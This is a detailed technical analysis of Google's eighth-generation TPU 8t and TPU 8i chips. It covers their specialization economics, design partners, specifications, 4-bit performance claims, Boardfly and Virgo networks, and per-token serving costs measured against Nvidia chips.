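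TPU 8i uses none of the three proposals on memory. The first is to stack flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks ordinary memory dies. One stack could hold 512 gigabytes, against 48 for a comparable HBM stack, and deliver data at the same rate. But flash takes much longer to start each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit the weights but not the KV cache, which changes with every token. Of the other two proposals, one puts processors next to the memory and the other stacks processors and memory vertically.

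Ma and Patterson call the current approach, with big, fast processors, many HBM stacks and links built for bandwidth, a mismatch for decode. TPU 8i is fairly conservative in these respects. It has new links, but it also has eight HBM stacks and 80 percent of TPU 8t's peak arithmetic speed. It can use that speed for prefill and for the weight updates in post-training, which it has to handle as well as decode.

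The paper's similarity to the chip is weak evidence that Google chose correctly. Both authors work at Google DeepMind, and they thank Dean, Vahdat and Norm Jouppi for comments on a draft. Google had nearly finished TPU 8i by then, so the paper can't have influenced it much. More likely, the paper made public what Google's engineers had been arguing among themselves.

### When a second design pays for itself

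A better serving chip is worth building only if Google makes enough of them. Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the company then builds a thousand or a million. The costs include engineers, testing, software and the masks that a factory uses to print the circuits. Each chip then saves a little money compared with using a general design for the same work. The second design breaks even when

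$$\text{chips built} = \frac{\text{fixed cost of the design}}{\text{saving per hour} \times \text{hours of use}}$$

Here is an example with assumed numbers. The second design costs $500 million, and each chip costs $1.03 an hour to own and run. Running around the clock for four years, or 35,040 hours, a chip costs about $36,100. If specialization saves 10 percent of that, or about $3,610 per chip, Google breaks even at about 139,000 chips.

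The hourly figure is plausible. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* values the first 400,000 Ironwood chips for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at an estimated $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. Spread over four years, that is 71 cents an hour, which leaves 32 cents for electricity, cooling and other costs. The design cost is more of a guess because Google does not publish what it spends on a chip, and the break-even point changes in proportion to that cost.

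| Fixed cost | 5% saving | 10% saving | 20% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 277,000 chips | 139,000 | 69,000 |
| $1 billion | 554,000 | 277,000 | 139,000 |
| $2 billion | 1,108,000 | 554,000 | 277,000 |

Google's volumes are large enough for most of these cases. The Next Web gives projected shipments of 4.3 million TPUs of all models in 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Such projections can be badly wrong, but TPU 8i would need to be only about 3 percent of the 2026 total to reach 139,000 chips. The worst case in the table, 1.1 million chips, is about 11 percent of the 2027 projection.

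The same arithmetic may explain why Google once turned the idea down. Even the 100,000 or more first-generation TPUs it built might have fallen short of 139,000. The comparison is rough because chips were cheaper to design in 2015, but it fits Dean's remark that specialization "now" made sense, if he meant that there was finally enough serving to pay for it.

Google had to make this judgment before the largest orders arrived. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis described huge upward revisions to TPU production, a build-out of more than a gigawatt for Anthropic, and interest from Meta, xAI and OpenAI. A year later the TPU business had nearly 100 customers, some with TPUs in their own data centers (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). In 2024 Google could count on demand from its own products and a much smaller cloud business. With a break-even point in the low hundreds of thousands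 of chips, that may well have been enough.

The calculation depends most on how much specialization saves, which outsiders can't observe. Google says that TPU 8i gives 80 percent better performance per dollar than Ironwood, or the same work for 44 percent less money. Google would need only 31,000 chips to break even if all of that saving came from specialization, but a single eighth-generation chip for both jobs would also have improved on Ironwood. The saving from specialization should be measured against that single chip, which Google never built. Jouppi's earlier remark about giving up the last 10 to 20 percent of optimization to keep a chip flexible suggests that 10 percent is a reasonable guess.

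The formula leaves out the cost of idle chips. An operator with a single design can serve users during the day and train on the same chips at night. With two designs, some chips may sit idle while others are overloaded. If that wasted the equivalent of 5 percent of the chip's cost, it would cancel half the saving and double the break-even point to 277,000. Google limited this risk by making each chip able to do the other's job, though less efficiently.

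The calculation so far assumes that Google wants to do a fixed amount of work for less money, but in 2026 it was short of chips. Quartz reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had confirmed to Bloomberg that Google was directing its limited supply to leading AI developers. Vahdat named electricity as another limit. In a shortage, a chip that does 10 percent more work brings in more revenue, which can be worth far more than a 10 percent saving. According to *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year, creating upside for MediaTek* (Liu, 2026), Kurian has said that Google earns back its investment in servers that use its own chips in less than a year. At that rate, a $25,000 chip would earn $100,000 over four years, and 10 percent more output would be worth $10,000. Google would then break even at 50,000 chips. Earnings are unlikely to stay that high for four years, because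 newer chips will push prices down, but they would have to fall by nearly two-thirds before the extra output was worth no more than the $3,610 saving.

### Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell

Google decides what a TPU should contain, and a partner helps turn that design into a chip that a factory can make. Broadcom had been the only such partner since 2015. For the eighth generation, Google added MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom handles TPU 8t and MediaTek handles TPU 8i.

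Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated that using two partners could cut the cost per chip by up to 30 percent compared with buying only from Broadcom. At $25,000 per chip, that would save up to $7,500, twice the saving from specialization in the example above. The real saving is probably smaller, because Arya gave a maximum and the $25,000 includes the rest of the rack.

Google may have split the TPU mainly to stop depending on Broadcom. Having two designs makes it easier to bring in another company, because each partner can take responsibility for a whole chip and Google doesn't have to pay two teams to lay out the same one. Giving MediaTek the inference chip would also make sense if Google expected to need more inference chips than training chips, because the cheaper supplier would get the larger order.

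The needs of serving explain the differences between the two chips better than a wish for cheaper suppliers does. TPU 8i has a different network, more HBM and three times as much SRAM as TPU 8t. Those differences cost money to design, and they closely match the needs of decode. Google could have brought in MediaTek without splitting the TPU, either by giving one generation to Broadcom and the next to MediaTek or by dividing the parts of a single chip between them. It could also have split the TPU and had Broadcom design both chips. The prospect of a second supplier probably made the project easier to approve.

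Using two design partners strengthens Google's bargaining position more than it protects its supply. Each chip still has a single design partner, so if MediaTek ran into trouble, Broadcom could not simply take over TPU 8i. Google could serve models on TPU 8t in the meantime, at a higher cost. Both chips also depend on the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, and on the same type of memory.

A second partner can also help Google get more chips made. The bottleneck is often CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins a processor to its HBM. The research firm TrendForce reported in December 2025 that MediaTek had booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for the TPU program and might need as many as 150,000 by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. If each wafer yielded only ten chips, the first booking would produce 200,000, which is past the break-even point in the example. TrendForce's report also supports Vahdat's dating,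 because a company that had booked production capacity by December 2025 must have been working on the chip for some time.

Broadcom has not lost much so far. It will keep its role until at least 2031, according to an April 2026 filing. TrendForce expects Broadcom's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to rise from 13 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, much of it for TPUs.

On April 20, two days before the launch, Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google was developing inference chips with Marvell, another American chip designer. This project was separate from TPU 8i, the inference chip Google was about to launch, which MediaTek had worked on. Google and Marvell officially announced their project in August. Evertiq's *Marvell and Google expand custom silicon partnership* (2026) describes an agreement covering a range of products connected with TPUs. Marvell's filing, which 郑 (2026) summarized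 for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, lists inference accelerators as well as controllers for storage, memory and networks.

Google also received the right to buy up to 58.97 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each, or about $12.2 billion. Nearly all of that right depends on sales and comes in 240 portions, one for every $500 million of revenue that Marvell earns from custom products under the deal, so Google would get the last portion only after $120 billion of sales. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Google mainly wants more sources of supply to support its growth and does not intend to replace Broadcom. The list of partners may grow again with the tenth generation. In *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, Liu (2026) expects that generation to have several vendors.

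### Three nanometers or two

Reports disagree about how TSMC makes the two chips. Tom's Hardware says that both use its 3-nanometer family of processes, while The Next Web reported 2 nanometers, the following generation, and a release in late 2027. (The numbers are now names for generations and don't measure any part of the circuit.)

The 3-nanometer report is much more likely to be right. Vahdat promised in the launch post that both chips would be generally available later in 2026, which rules out The Next Web's date and makes the manufacturing process it reported doubtful too. By November 2026 Google was already adding new versions to the eighth generation.

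The memory is also evidence of the earlier process, though less direct. TPU 8i reads 8,601 gigabytes per second from eight HBM stacks, or about 1,075 from each, and TPU 8t gets about 1,090 from each of its six. Ma and Patterson give a maximum per stack of 1,254 for HBM3E, which dates from 2023, and 2,048 for HBM4, which arrived in 2026. Google evidently used the older memory, as Tom's Hardware says, and a chip meant for late 2027 would more likely have had the newer kind. The Next Web may have reported plans for a later TPU.

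## The two chips announced in April 2026

TPU 8t does arithmetic faster, while TPU 8i has more memory and shorter paths between chips. Google published the full specifications in April 2026. Google Cloud still listed both chips as "Coming soon" in November, when Google announced two more versions, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max. Nearly all the performance claims about the original two therefore come from Google.

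### Arithmetic and memory

The table compares both chips with Ironwood, the baseline for most of Google's claims. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A pod is the largest group of chips that Google connects through the chips' own links.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Both jobs | Pre-training | Post-training and serving |
| Peak speed (petaflops) | 4.6 (8-bit) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 10.1 (4-bit) |
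| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | About 7,370 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Links to other chips | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Special units | SparseCores | SparseCores, LLM Decoder Engine | Collectives Acceleration Engine |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |
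| Peak calculations per byte of HBM bandwidth | About 630 | About 1,930 | About 1,174 |
| Batch needed to keep the arithmetic busy | About 310 | About 480 | About 290 |

The last two rows follow from the others. For TPU 8t,

$$\frac{12.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{calculations per second}}{6.528 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 1{,}930\ \text{calculations per byte}$$

With 4-bit weights, a batch of B sequences needs 4B calculations per byte of weights, so arithmetic becomes the limit on TPU 8t at a batch of about 480. On TPU 8i, this happens at about 290. Ironwood's weights take up at least one byte each at its peak speed, so a batch needs 2B calculations per byte and arithmetic becomes the limit at about 310.

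These batch sizes are for dense weights, which every token uses. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the batch must be 32 times larger, or about 15,400 tokens on TPU 8t and 9,400 on TPU 8i. The training batch in the earlier example, with 16,000 tokens per chip and about 500 per expert, is only slightly above TPU 8t's threshold. An inference server would rarely come close to either threshold.

By this measure TPU 8t is the more specialized of the two. TPU 8i has nearly the same balance of arithmetic and memory as Ironwood, while TPU 8t needs a batch 50 percent larger, partly because Google gave it six HBM stacks instead of Ironwood's eight. As a result, TPU 8t reads its memory about 11 percent more slowly than Ironwood. TechTarget reported that TPU 8t had twice the memory bandwidth of the previous generation, but Google actually doubled the bandwidth of the links between chips. heise online's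 *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives TPU 8t only four stacks, which is probably also a mistake. TPU 8t's 216 gigabytes equal six stacks of 36 gigabytes, the same stack size as in TPU 8i.

At Hot Chips, Google's engineers showed the audience the two chips without names and asked which was for inference, according to ServeTheHome. Most people correctly chose the larger one, which has eight stacks of HBM. That chip, TPU 8i, has 29 gigabytes of HBM and 38 megabytes of SRAM for each petaflop of peak speed, compared with 17 gigabytes and 10 megabytes on the training chip, TPU 8t.

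### Four-bit arithmetic and the "nearly 3x" claim

Most of TPU 8t's extra speed comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Gupta and Mugazambi say that native 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the matrix units. It also halves the bytes the chip has to move for each weight.

Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which causes a problem in training. In the most common 4-bit format, the values on either side of 1.5 are 1 and 2. If a training step should raise a weight from 1.5 to 1.501, the chip rounds the result back to 1.5 and the correction is lost. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, as StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains, and use 4 bits only for the working copies in the large multiplications. After 250 such corrections, the master copy reaches 1.75 and the working copy can move up to 2.

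Vahdat wrote that a TPU 8t pod has "nearly 3x" the computing performance of a pod from the previous generation, Ironwood. The figures are 121 exaflops for TPU 8t and 42.5 for Ironwood, a ratio of 2.85. Bajarin (2026), in *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, describes a Google slide that labeled both figures as 4-bit. But The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives 42.5 exaflops as Ironwood's 8-bit speed, and Ibarra and colleagues confirm that Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic.

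The slide's label is defensible, because Ironwood can still process 4-bit numbers. As xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out, it just does so at its 8-bit speed. For a developer who can use 4-bit numbers, then, the new pod really is nearly three times as fast at its peak. For one who cannot, the gain is much smaller. If 4-bit arithmetic doubles TPU 8t's throughput, its 8-bit speed should be about 6.3 petaflops per chip, or 60.5 exaflops per pod:

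$$\frac{60.5}{42.5} \approx 1.42$$

At equal precision, the pod is about 42 percent faster, because each chip is about 37 percent faster and the pod has 4 percent more chips. Google has not published the 8-bit speed, so this estimate assumes that "doubling" means exactly twice.

Real training falls in between. Google's engineers said at Hot Chips that not every function can use 4-bit numbers and that the chip has to handle a mixture of precisions well. If half the calculations run in 4 bits and the rest in 8, the pod's peak advantage over Ironwood is 1.9-fold. If 80 percent run in 4 bits, it is 2.4-fold.

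Google also claims up to 2.7 times better performance per dollar for training. That matches the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds, 12.6 to 4.6 petaflops. Google may have calculated the figure by comparing those peaks at a similar cost per chip. If so, the figure depends on 4-bit arithmetic in the same way.

The labels for TPU 8i are harder to reconcile. Google's slide shows an inference pod going from 1.2 exaflops to 11.6, both labeled 8-bit, and heise online repeats the second figure. The pod has 1,152 chips, so 11.6 exaflops is 10.1 petaflops per chip, exactly what Gupta and Mugazambi list as the chip's 4-bit speed. If both labels were right, TPU 8i would gain no speed from 4-bit arithmetic and would be 60 percent faster than the training chip at 8-bit arithmetic. More likely, the slide's label is wrong and TPU 8i is only about 10 percent faster than Ironwood at equal precision. Most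 of the 80 percent gain in performance per dollar that Google claims for serving must then come from 4-bit numbers, memory, links or price.

The nearly tenfold increase on that slide comes more from the larger pod than from the chip itself. Google compared a pod of 1,152 TPU 8i chips with an Ironwood inference pod of 256, although Ironwood's largest pods have 9,216. Only 1,024 of the 1,152 chips are active at a time, which reduces the usable total to 10.3 exaflops.

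### SparseCores and the rest of TPU 8t

Faster multiplication helps less if the rest of the chip is slow. Between multiplications, a separate vector unit does smaller jobs such as converting numbers to 4 bits and turning attention scores into proportions. Suppose a layer needs 8 milliseconds of matrix work and 3 of vector work, one after the other. Doubling the matrix unit's speed cuts the total from 11 milliseconds to 7. If the two units also work at the same time, the total falls to 4. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google rebalanced TPU 8t's vector unit to allow more of this overlap.

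SparseCores are small processors that Google designed for table lookups, another kind of work that suits a matrix unit badly. A recommendation model uses a table with a row of numbers for each video, product or user, and the table can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. To rank videos for one person, the chip has to fetch a few rows from scattered places and combine them. This takes little multiplication, and the rows can't be identified until the request arrives.

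They also proved useful for mixture-of-experts models. After the router chooses experts for each token, the chip has to sort the tokens by expert, send them to the right chips, collect the results and add them up in the right proportions. StorageReview notes that this is the same gather-and-scatter pattern. Each expert also gets a different number of tokens at every step, so the messages vary in size.

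Google also lists an "LLM Decoder Engine" among TPU 8t's special features, but its architecture article does not describe it. All About Circuits says only that the engine speeds up autoregressive work, in which a model produces each token from the ones before it.

### The 9,600-chip pod

TPU 8t keeps the three-dimensional torus, in which each chip has direct links to six neighbors, two in each dimension. This layout works well for the all-reduce.

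In a row of four chips, for example, each chip starts with its own list of partial sums. Every chip cuts its list into four parts and passes one part to the next chip, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three steps, each chip holds a quarter of the finished total. In three more steps, the chips pass these quarters around until each chip has all four. Each message travels over only one link, and all the links are in use throughout.

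Training software can use each dimension of the torus for a different kind of traffic. StorageReview describes a typical arrangement in which one dimension combines the corrections from different texts, another combines the pieces of a divided matrix, and the third passes results from one group of layers to the next.

A pod of 9,600 chips has 2.07 petabytes of HBM. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 6.4 terabytes even at 32 bits each. The pod has plenty of room for the weights, the other values that training stores for each weight, and the intermediate results for a very large batch.

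### Virgo

When a training run needs more than one pod, the pods communicate over Virgo, a network that Google introduced with TPU 8t. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes three network layers. The chips' own links carry traffic within a pod, Virgo carries traffic between pods, and Google's older Jupiter network connects the chips to storage and ordinary computers. Previously, traffic between pods used the general data center network.

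One Virgo network can join about 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or fourteen pods. It needs only two layers of switches because each switch has many ports, and Google says its delay in light traffic is 40 percent lower than before. The network is non-blocking, so half the chips can send to the other half at full speed. Training needs this capacity because the chips all send at once. In ordinary data centers, computers rarely do this, so designers often save money by giving the upper layers of the network less capacity. Siman-Tov and Singh show training traffic bursts that last less than a millisecond and completely fill the links, and one slow machine can delay the entire run.

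Each chip has 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth on the Virgo network, up from 100 on the previous generation. If fourteen pods each held a full copy of the 1.6-trillion-weight model and combined their 16-bit corrections, each pod would contribute 3.2 terabytes, or about 333 megabytes per chip. An all-reduce sends nearly twice that amount, which takes at best 12 milliseconds at the new speed and 50 at the old one. According to xpu.pub, moving data can take up 30 percent of training time. If all of that time went to transfers over Virgo, a fourfold increase in speed would shorten the run by 22 percent.

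Virgo is still much slower than the links within a pod, which carry 19.2 terabits per second per chip, counting both directions, so developers have to keep most traffic inside the pods. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect more than a million TPUs across several sites into one training cluster. StorageReview adds that no current deployment has reached that size.

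### The goodput target

Google's target for TPU 8t is more than 97 percent goodput, the share of time in which a system makes real progress on its work. This is difficult because the chips depend on one another. Vahdat told reporters that "if any one chip fails, computation stops," according to TechTarget.

Google has not published its failure rates, but an assumed rate illustrates how demanding the 97 percent goodput target is. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a pod of 9,600 has a failure about every four and a half hours. The target allows 43 lost minutes a day, or about 8 minutes per failure. With fourteen pods working on one run, a chip fails every 20 minutes, and the allowance falls to 35 seconds per failure. That time has to cover finding the fault, replacing the chip, loading the last saved copy of the model and repeating the work done since that copy was saved.

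Several features of the system shorten those steps. The pod uses optical circuit switches, which steer light between fibers with tiny mirrors, so the system can disconnect a failed chip and connect a spare without anyone moving a cable. Software checks for machines that have slowed down or stopped. The chips also test themselves when idle, because a faulty chip may keep running and produce wrong numbers, which can spread through the model before anyone notices.

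Faster storage shortens reloading. A saved copy of the 1.6-trillion-weight model takes about 19 terabytes, at 12 bytes per weight for the master copy and the optimizer's records. Loading it takes 2 seconds at the 10 terabytes per second Google now quotes for its storage service. At last year's speed it would take 19 seconds, more than half of the 35 available. TPU 8t can also copy data from storage straight into its HBM, whereas earlier TPUs had to pass it through the host computer's memory first.

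A chip waiting for a message during a normal training step still counts as productive when goodput is measured. The pod's useful output will therefore be well below its peak of 121 exaflops, even if Google meets its target of 97 percent goodput.

### The Collectives Acceleration Engine

TPU 8i has a single Collectives Acceleration Engine in place of the four SparseCores that Ironwood had on its compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The engine sits on a separate die that holds the network connections.

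The engine's main advantage is its position beside the network ports. Suppose a chip has to add its own partial sums to those from a neighbor and send the total to the next chip. Without the engine, the incoming numbers cross from the network die to a compute die and may go through HBM, and the total then has to cross back. Doing the addition in the engine avoids both trips. Google says this reduces the on-chip delay of a collective by up to a factor of five.

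Ironwood's SparseCores could also run collectives. Ibarra and colleagues report that moving one collective to the SparseCores and overlapping its stages raised throughput by 4 to 14 percent in a test with long inputs. For small collectives, however, handing the work to a SparseCore took more time than it saved, so Google's software keeps those on the main processor. Google wanted something else for serving because decode for a small number of users consists largely of small collectives.

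Removing the SparseCores has a drawback, because they also sorted tokens for the experts. This hardly matters with small batches. On Ironwood, engineers rearranged the tokens faster with an ordinary matrix multiplication, which raised throughput by 7 percent with 64 requests at a time and 5 percent with 128. With large batches, the SparseCores were worth using. TPU 8i therefore probably gives up some efficiency in cheap, high-volume serving to get faster replies.

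### Boardfly

The network makes a similar trade. In a torus, a message to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Google's example is a torus of 1,024 chips, measuring 8 by 8 by 16. Because each row closes into a ring, the farthest chip is half a ring away in each dimension:

$$\frac{8}{2} + \frac{8}{2} + \frac{16}{2} = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16\ \text{hops}$$

In Boardfly the maximum is seven. The network has three levels. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and 36 groups form a pod. Every board in a group has a direct copper link to every other, and every group has a direct optical link to every other. The longest route between two groups is then:

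1. across the first board, to the chip with the link to the right neighboring board;
2. over copper to that board;
3. across it, to the chip with the optical link to the right group;
4. over fiber to that group;
5. across the board where the message arrives;
6. over copper to the destination board;
7. across that board to the destination chip.

The number of links fits this design. Each board has 16 links leading off it and uses 11 of them within its group. The other five links on each of the group's eight boards give the group 40 optical links, enough for one to each of the 35 other groups, with five left over.

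The count of seven hops is based on each chip on a board linking directly to the other three. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the board that way in a caption, but elsewhere they call it a ring. In a ring, opposite chips would be two hops apart, so some routes could be longer. Full connection is more likely because Google has said that it added ports for Boardfly, and full connection would give each chip seven links (three on the board and four leading off it) instead of the torus's six.

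The drop from 16 hops to seven, a 56 percent reduction, applies only to the two chips that are farthest apart. The average distance falls by roughly a third, from eight hops in the torus to about five and a half in Boardfly with the simple routing above. The longest route still matters a great deal, because in an all-to-all exchange the next layer often cannot start until the last message arrives. Shorter routes also leave more bandwidth free, since a message takes up capacity on every link it crosses.

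Delay depends on more than the number of hops. Ibarra and colleagues report that in many of their tests with small messages between experts, a TPU torus had lower latency than Nvidia's network, in which every message makes a single hop through a switch. Google claims that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50 percent for communication-heavy work.

The collectives engine and Boardfly help most when a server produces tokens quickly. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 exchanges between chips for every token. Suppose each takes 10 microseconds, 4 inside the chips and 6 in the network. If the collectives engine cuts the time inside the chips to a fifth and Boardfly halves the time in the network, an exchange takes 3.8 microseconds, and the total per token falls from 1.16 milliseconds to 0.44. This saves more than a third of the wait when a server produces a token every 2 milliseconds, but users will not notice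 it when each token takes 20 milliseconds.

A torus is still better for training, where most messages are large and go to neighbors. It also scales further. TPU 8i's largest pod is about an eighth the size of TPU 8t's, though 1,024 chips are plenty to serve most models.

### Can the working set stay on the chip?

Google's boldest claim about TPU 8i is that its 384 megabytes of SRAM, combined with HBM, keep "a model's active working set entirely on-chip", as Vahdat wrote. Vahdat and Lohmeyer also wrote of "hosting massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". Gupta and Mugazambi more cautiously said that the chip can hold a larger KV cache than before.

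Take a model with 60 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values (called KV heads) that are 128 numbers wide, and store every number in one byte. The cache for one token is

$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 = 122{,}880\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 123 kilobytes, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. TPU 8i's SRAM can hold about 3,100 tokens of this, roughly five pages of text, if it holds nothing else. A context of a million tokens takes up 123 gigabytes and would need the SRAM of 320 chips. For a batch of 290 users, the SRAM of a single chip has room for about 11 tokens each.

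A more compact cache helps only a little. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, one chip holds about 5,500 tokens, and a million-token context needs 182 chips. If a model used a tenth as much memory per token, one chip could hold 55,000 tokens, which is enough for one user's long document but not for those of hundreds of users.

Google's claim is more plausible for a whole pod. The 1,024 active chips have 393 gigabytes of SRAM in total. DeepSeek-V3's weights would take up 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each, leaving 57 gigabytes, enough for the caches of about 800 users with 1,000 tokens each. An operator could serve the model without reading HBM and produce tokens extremely fast. But this would use more than a thousand expensive chips for about 800 short conversations and leave nearly 295 terabytes of HBM unused.

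In ordinary serving, the SRAM cannot replace much of the HBM because it is 750 times smaller. Reading all 288 gigabytes of HBM takes 33 milliseconds. Keeping 384 megabytes of that data permanently in SRAM shortens the read by 45 microseconds, or about 0.1 percent.

Perhaps Google meant only the data the chip is using at a given moment. The cache for a single layer is about 2 kilobytes per token, so 384 megabytes could hold one layer's cache for 187,500 tokens. But the chip then moves on to the next layer, and it has to read everything from HBM again for the next token.

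Extra SRAM still helps because the chip can fetch the next block of the cache while it works on the current one, provided both fit in SRAM. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case on Ironwood in which the blocks were so large that they left almost no room for fetching ahead. Engineers cut the number of tokens the chip processed at a time from 16,000 to 4,000, and decode became 49 percent faster on a small model. TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM, so it can fetch further ahead and keep its HBM busy more of the time, which is a more realistic benefit than avoiding HBM altogether.

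### Why either chip can do the other's job

The two chips share much of their design. Both have matrix and vector units, native 4-bit arithmetic, the same type of HBM and links of the same speed, and both need liquid cooling. Google also switched the host computers for both from Intel and AMD processors to Axion, its own Arm-based processor, and doubled the number of hosts per server so that preparing data and handling requests would not delay the TPUs.

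The same programs also run on both chips. Google's compiler, XLA, handles Boardfly and the collectives engine, so developers do not have to rewrite models written in frameworks such as JAX or PyTorch, though the fastest programs still need some tuning by hand.

Compared one to one, each chip should be moderately slower at the work the other was designed for. When memory bandwidth limits decode, TPU 8t should run at about 76 percent of TPU 8i's speed, the ratio of their bandwidths. When arithmetic limits training, TPU 8i should reach 80 percent of TPU 8t's speed. The network widens both gaps, because TPU 8t takes more hops to exchange small messages and TPU 8i is limited to much smaller pods. TPU 8i also lacks SparseCores for large recommendation models.

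These ratios also explain why Google assigns post-training to TPU 8i. Suppose a round of reinforcement learning takes 100 minutes on TPU 8i, with 80 spent generating answers by decode and 20 spent updating the weights. On TPU 8t, generating would take 105 minutes and updating 16, for a total of 121. TPU 8i is faster overall as long as it spends more than about 38 percent of the round generating. With very large batches, arithmetic might limit generation too, and TPU 8t would then catch up. A developer could also generate on one chip and update on the other, but would have to copy the new weights across after every round.

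### Unused circuits

Both chips can handle training and inference, but Google did not combine the best parts of each into one chip. The reason its engineers gave at Hot Chips was that "dark silicon", circuits that sit unused during a particular job, takes up area and part of the power budget.

Adding TPU 8i's extra 256 megabytes of SRAM to TPU 8t's single compute die could use up a fifth of the space. On TPUv4i, 128 megabytes took up about 110 square millimeters, and SRAM cells have shrunk by only about a fifth since then, so the extra 256 megabytes may occupy about 170. The largest die a factory can normally print is about 850 square millimeters. The SRAM would leave less room for multipliers, and TPU 8t's main job depends on fitting in as many as possible. A combined chip would also need two more HBM stacks, which pre-training would rarely use fully.

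The argument is weaker for the multipliers on TPU 8i, nearly all of which are idle when the chip decodes for one user. Prefill and post-training need them, but many operators run prefill on separate chips. A chip designed only for decoding could have had far fewer multipliers. TPU 8t also has some hardware of doubtful use if its LLM Decoder Engine does what its name suggests, because pre-training involves no decoding.

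## What a served token costs

Ironwood can process a million tokens for about three cents if Google pays only its own costs and users accept slow replies. A company that bought the chips and gave each user 100 tokens per second would spend about 18 cents. SemiAnalysis measured the speeds behind both figures but estimated the hourly costs. The only figure so far for TPU 8i is Google's claim of up to 80 percent better performance per dollar than Ironwood, which would make each token up to 44 percent cheaper.

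### From chip-hours to tokens

Since the operator pays for the chip by the hour, the cost of a token depends on how many the chip processes in that time:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{cost per chip-hour}}{\text{tokens per chip per hour}} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

Ibarra and colleagues put Google's own cost for Ironwood at $1.03 per chip-hour. In their test, each chip processed 9,364 tokens per second at the setting that gave each user 20 tokens per second:

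$$\frac{\$1.03}{9{,}364 \times 3{,}600} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx \$0.031$$

The formula assumes that the chip is busy for the whole hour. If traffic keeps it busy only half the time, the cost doubles to about six cents.

The three cents are an average over input and output tokens. Eight of every nine tokens in the test were input, which takes much less time per token than output. If the whole cost were assigned to output tokens, a million of them would cost about 28 cents.

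The mix of tokens can affect the cost per token more than the chip does. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a November 2026 dashboard, lists $0.044 per million tokens for requests of this shape on Nvidia's B200, and $0.007 for coding agents with the same model, chip and speed per user. An agent resends its whole history with every call, and the server already has most of it in the KV cache. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the median input in the coding sessions at 140,000 tokens and says a server could at best reuse about 99 percent of it. The reused tokens count toward the total but take very little computation.

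Customers pay much more than three cents. *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a page on the price-tracking site AI Model Matrix, lists the model from the Ironwood test at $0.39 per million input tokens and $2.34 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens brings in 0.56 cents and would cost Google 0.028 cents, a twentieth as much. The difference also has to cover idle chips, staff and the development of the model. Many customers also want faster replies, which cost more to serve. At 100 tokens per second on purchased Ironwood chips, the same request would cost about 0.17 cents, or 30 percent of the price.

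### The InferenceX test

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that serves the same models on different companies' chips at a range of speeds. Ibarra and colleagues tested Ironwood in September 2026 with Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from Alibaba. The model has 512 experts and uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026).

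Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The input was random, so no request could reuse another's cache. All the chips used 8-bit arithmetic and aggregated serving, in which the same chips do prefill and decode. The model generated one token per pass, without speculative decoding. The comparison was with Nvidia's B200 and B300. The costs in the table are for a company that owns the chips.

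| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At 20 tokens per second per user** | | | |
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| Average wait for the first token | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |
| **At 100 tokens per second per user** | | | |
| Tokens per second per chip (calculated from cost) | About 1,860 | About 2,160 | About 2,270 |
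| Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| **With a median response time of 20 seconds** | | | |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood delivered 50 percent more tokens per dollar than B200 and 96 percent more than B300. Most of the advantage came from its lower hourly cost, since it processed only 5 percent more tokens than either Nvidia chip.

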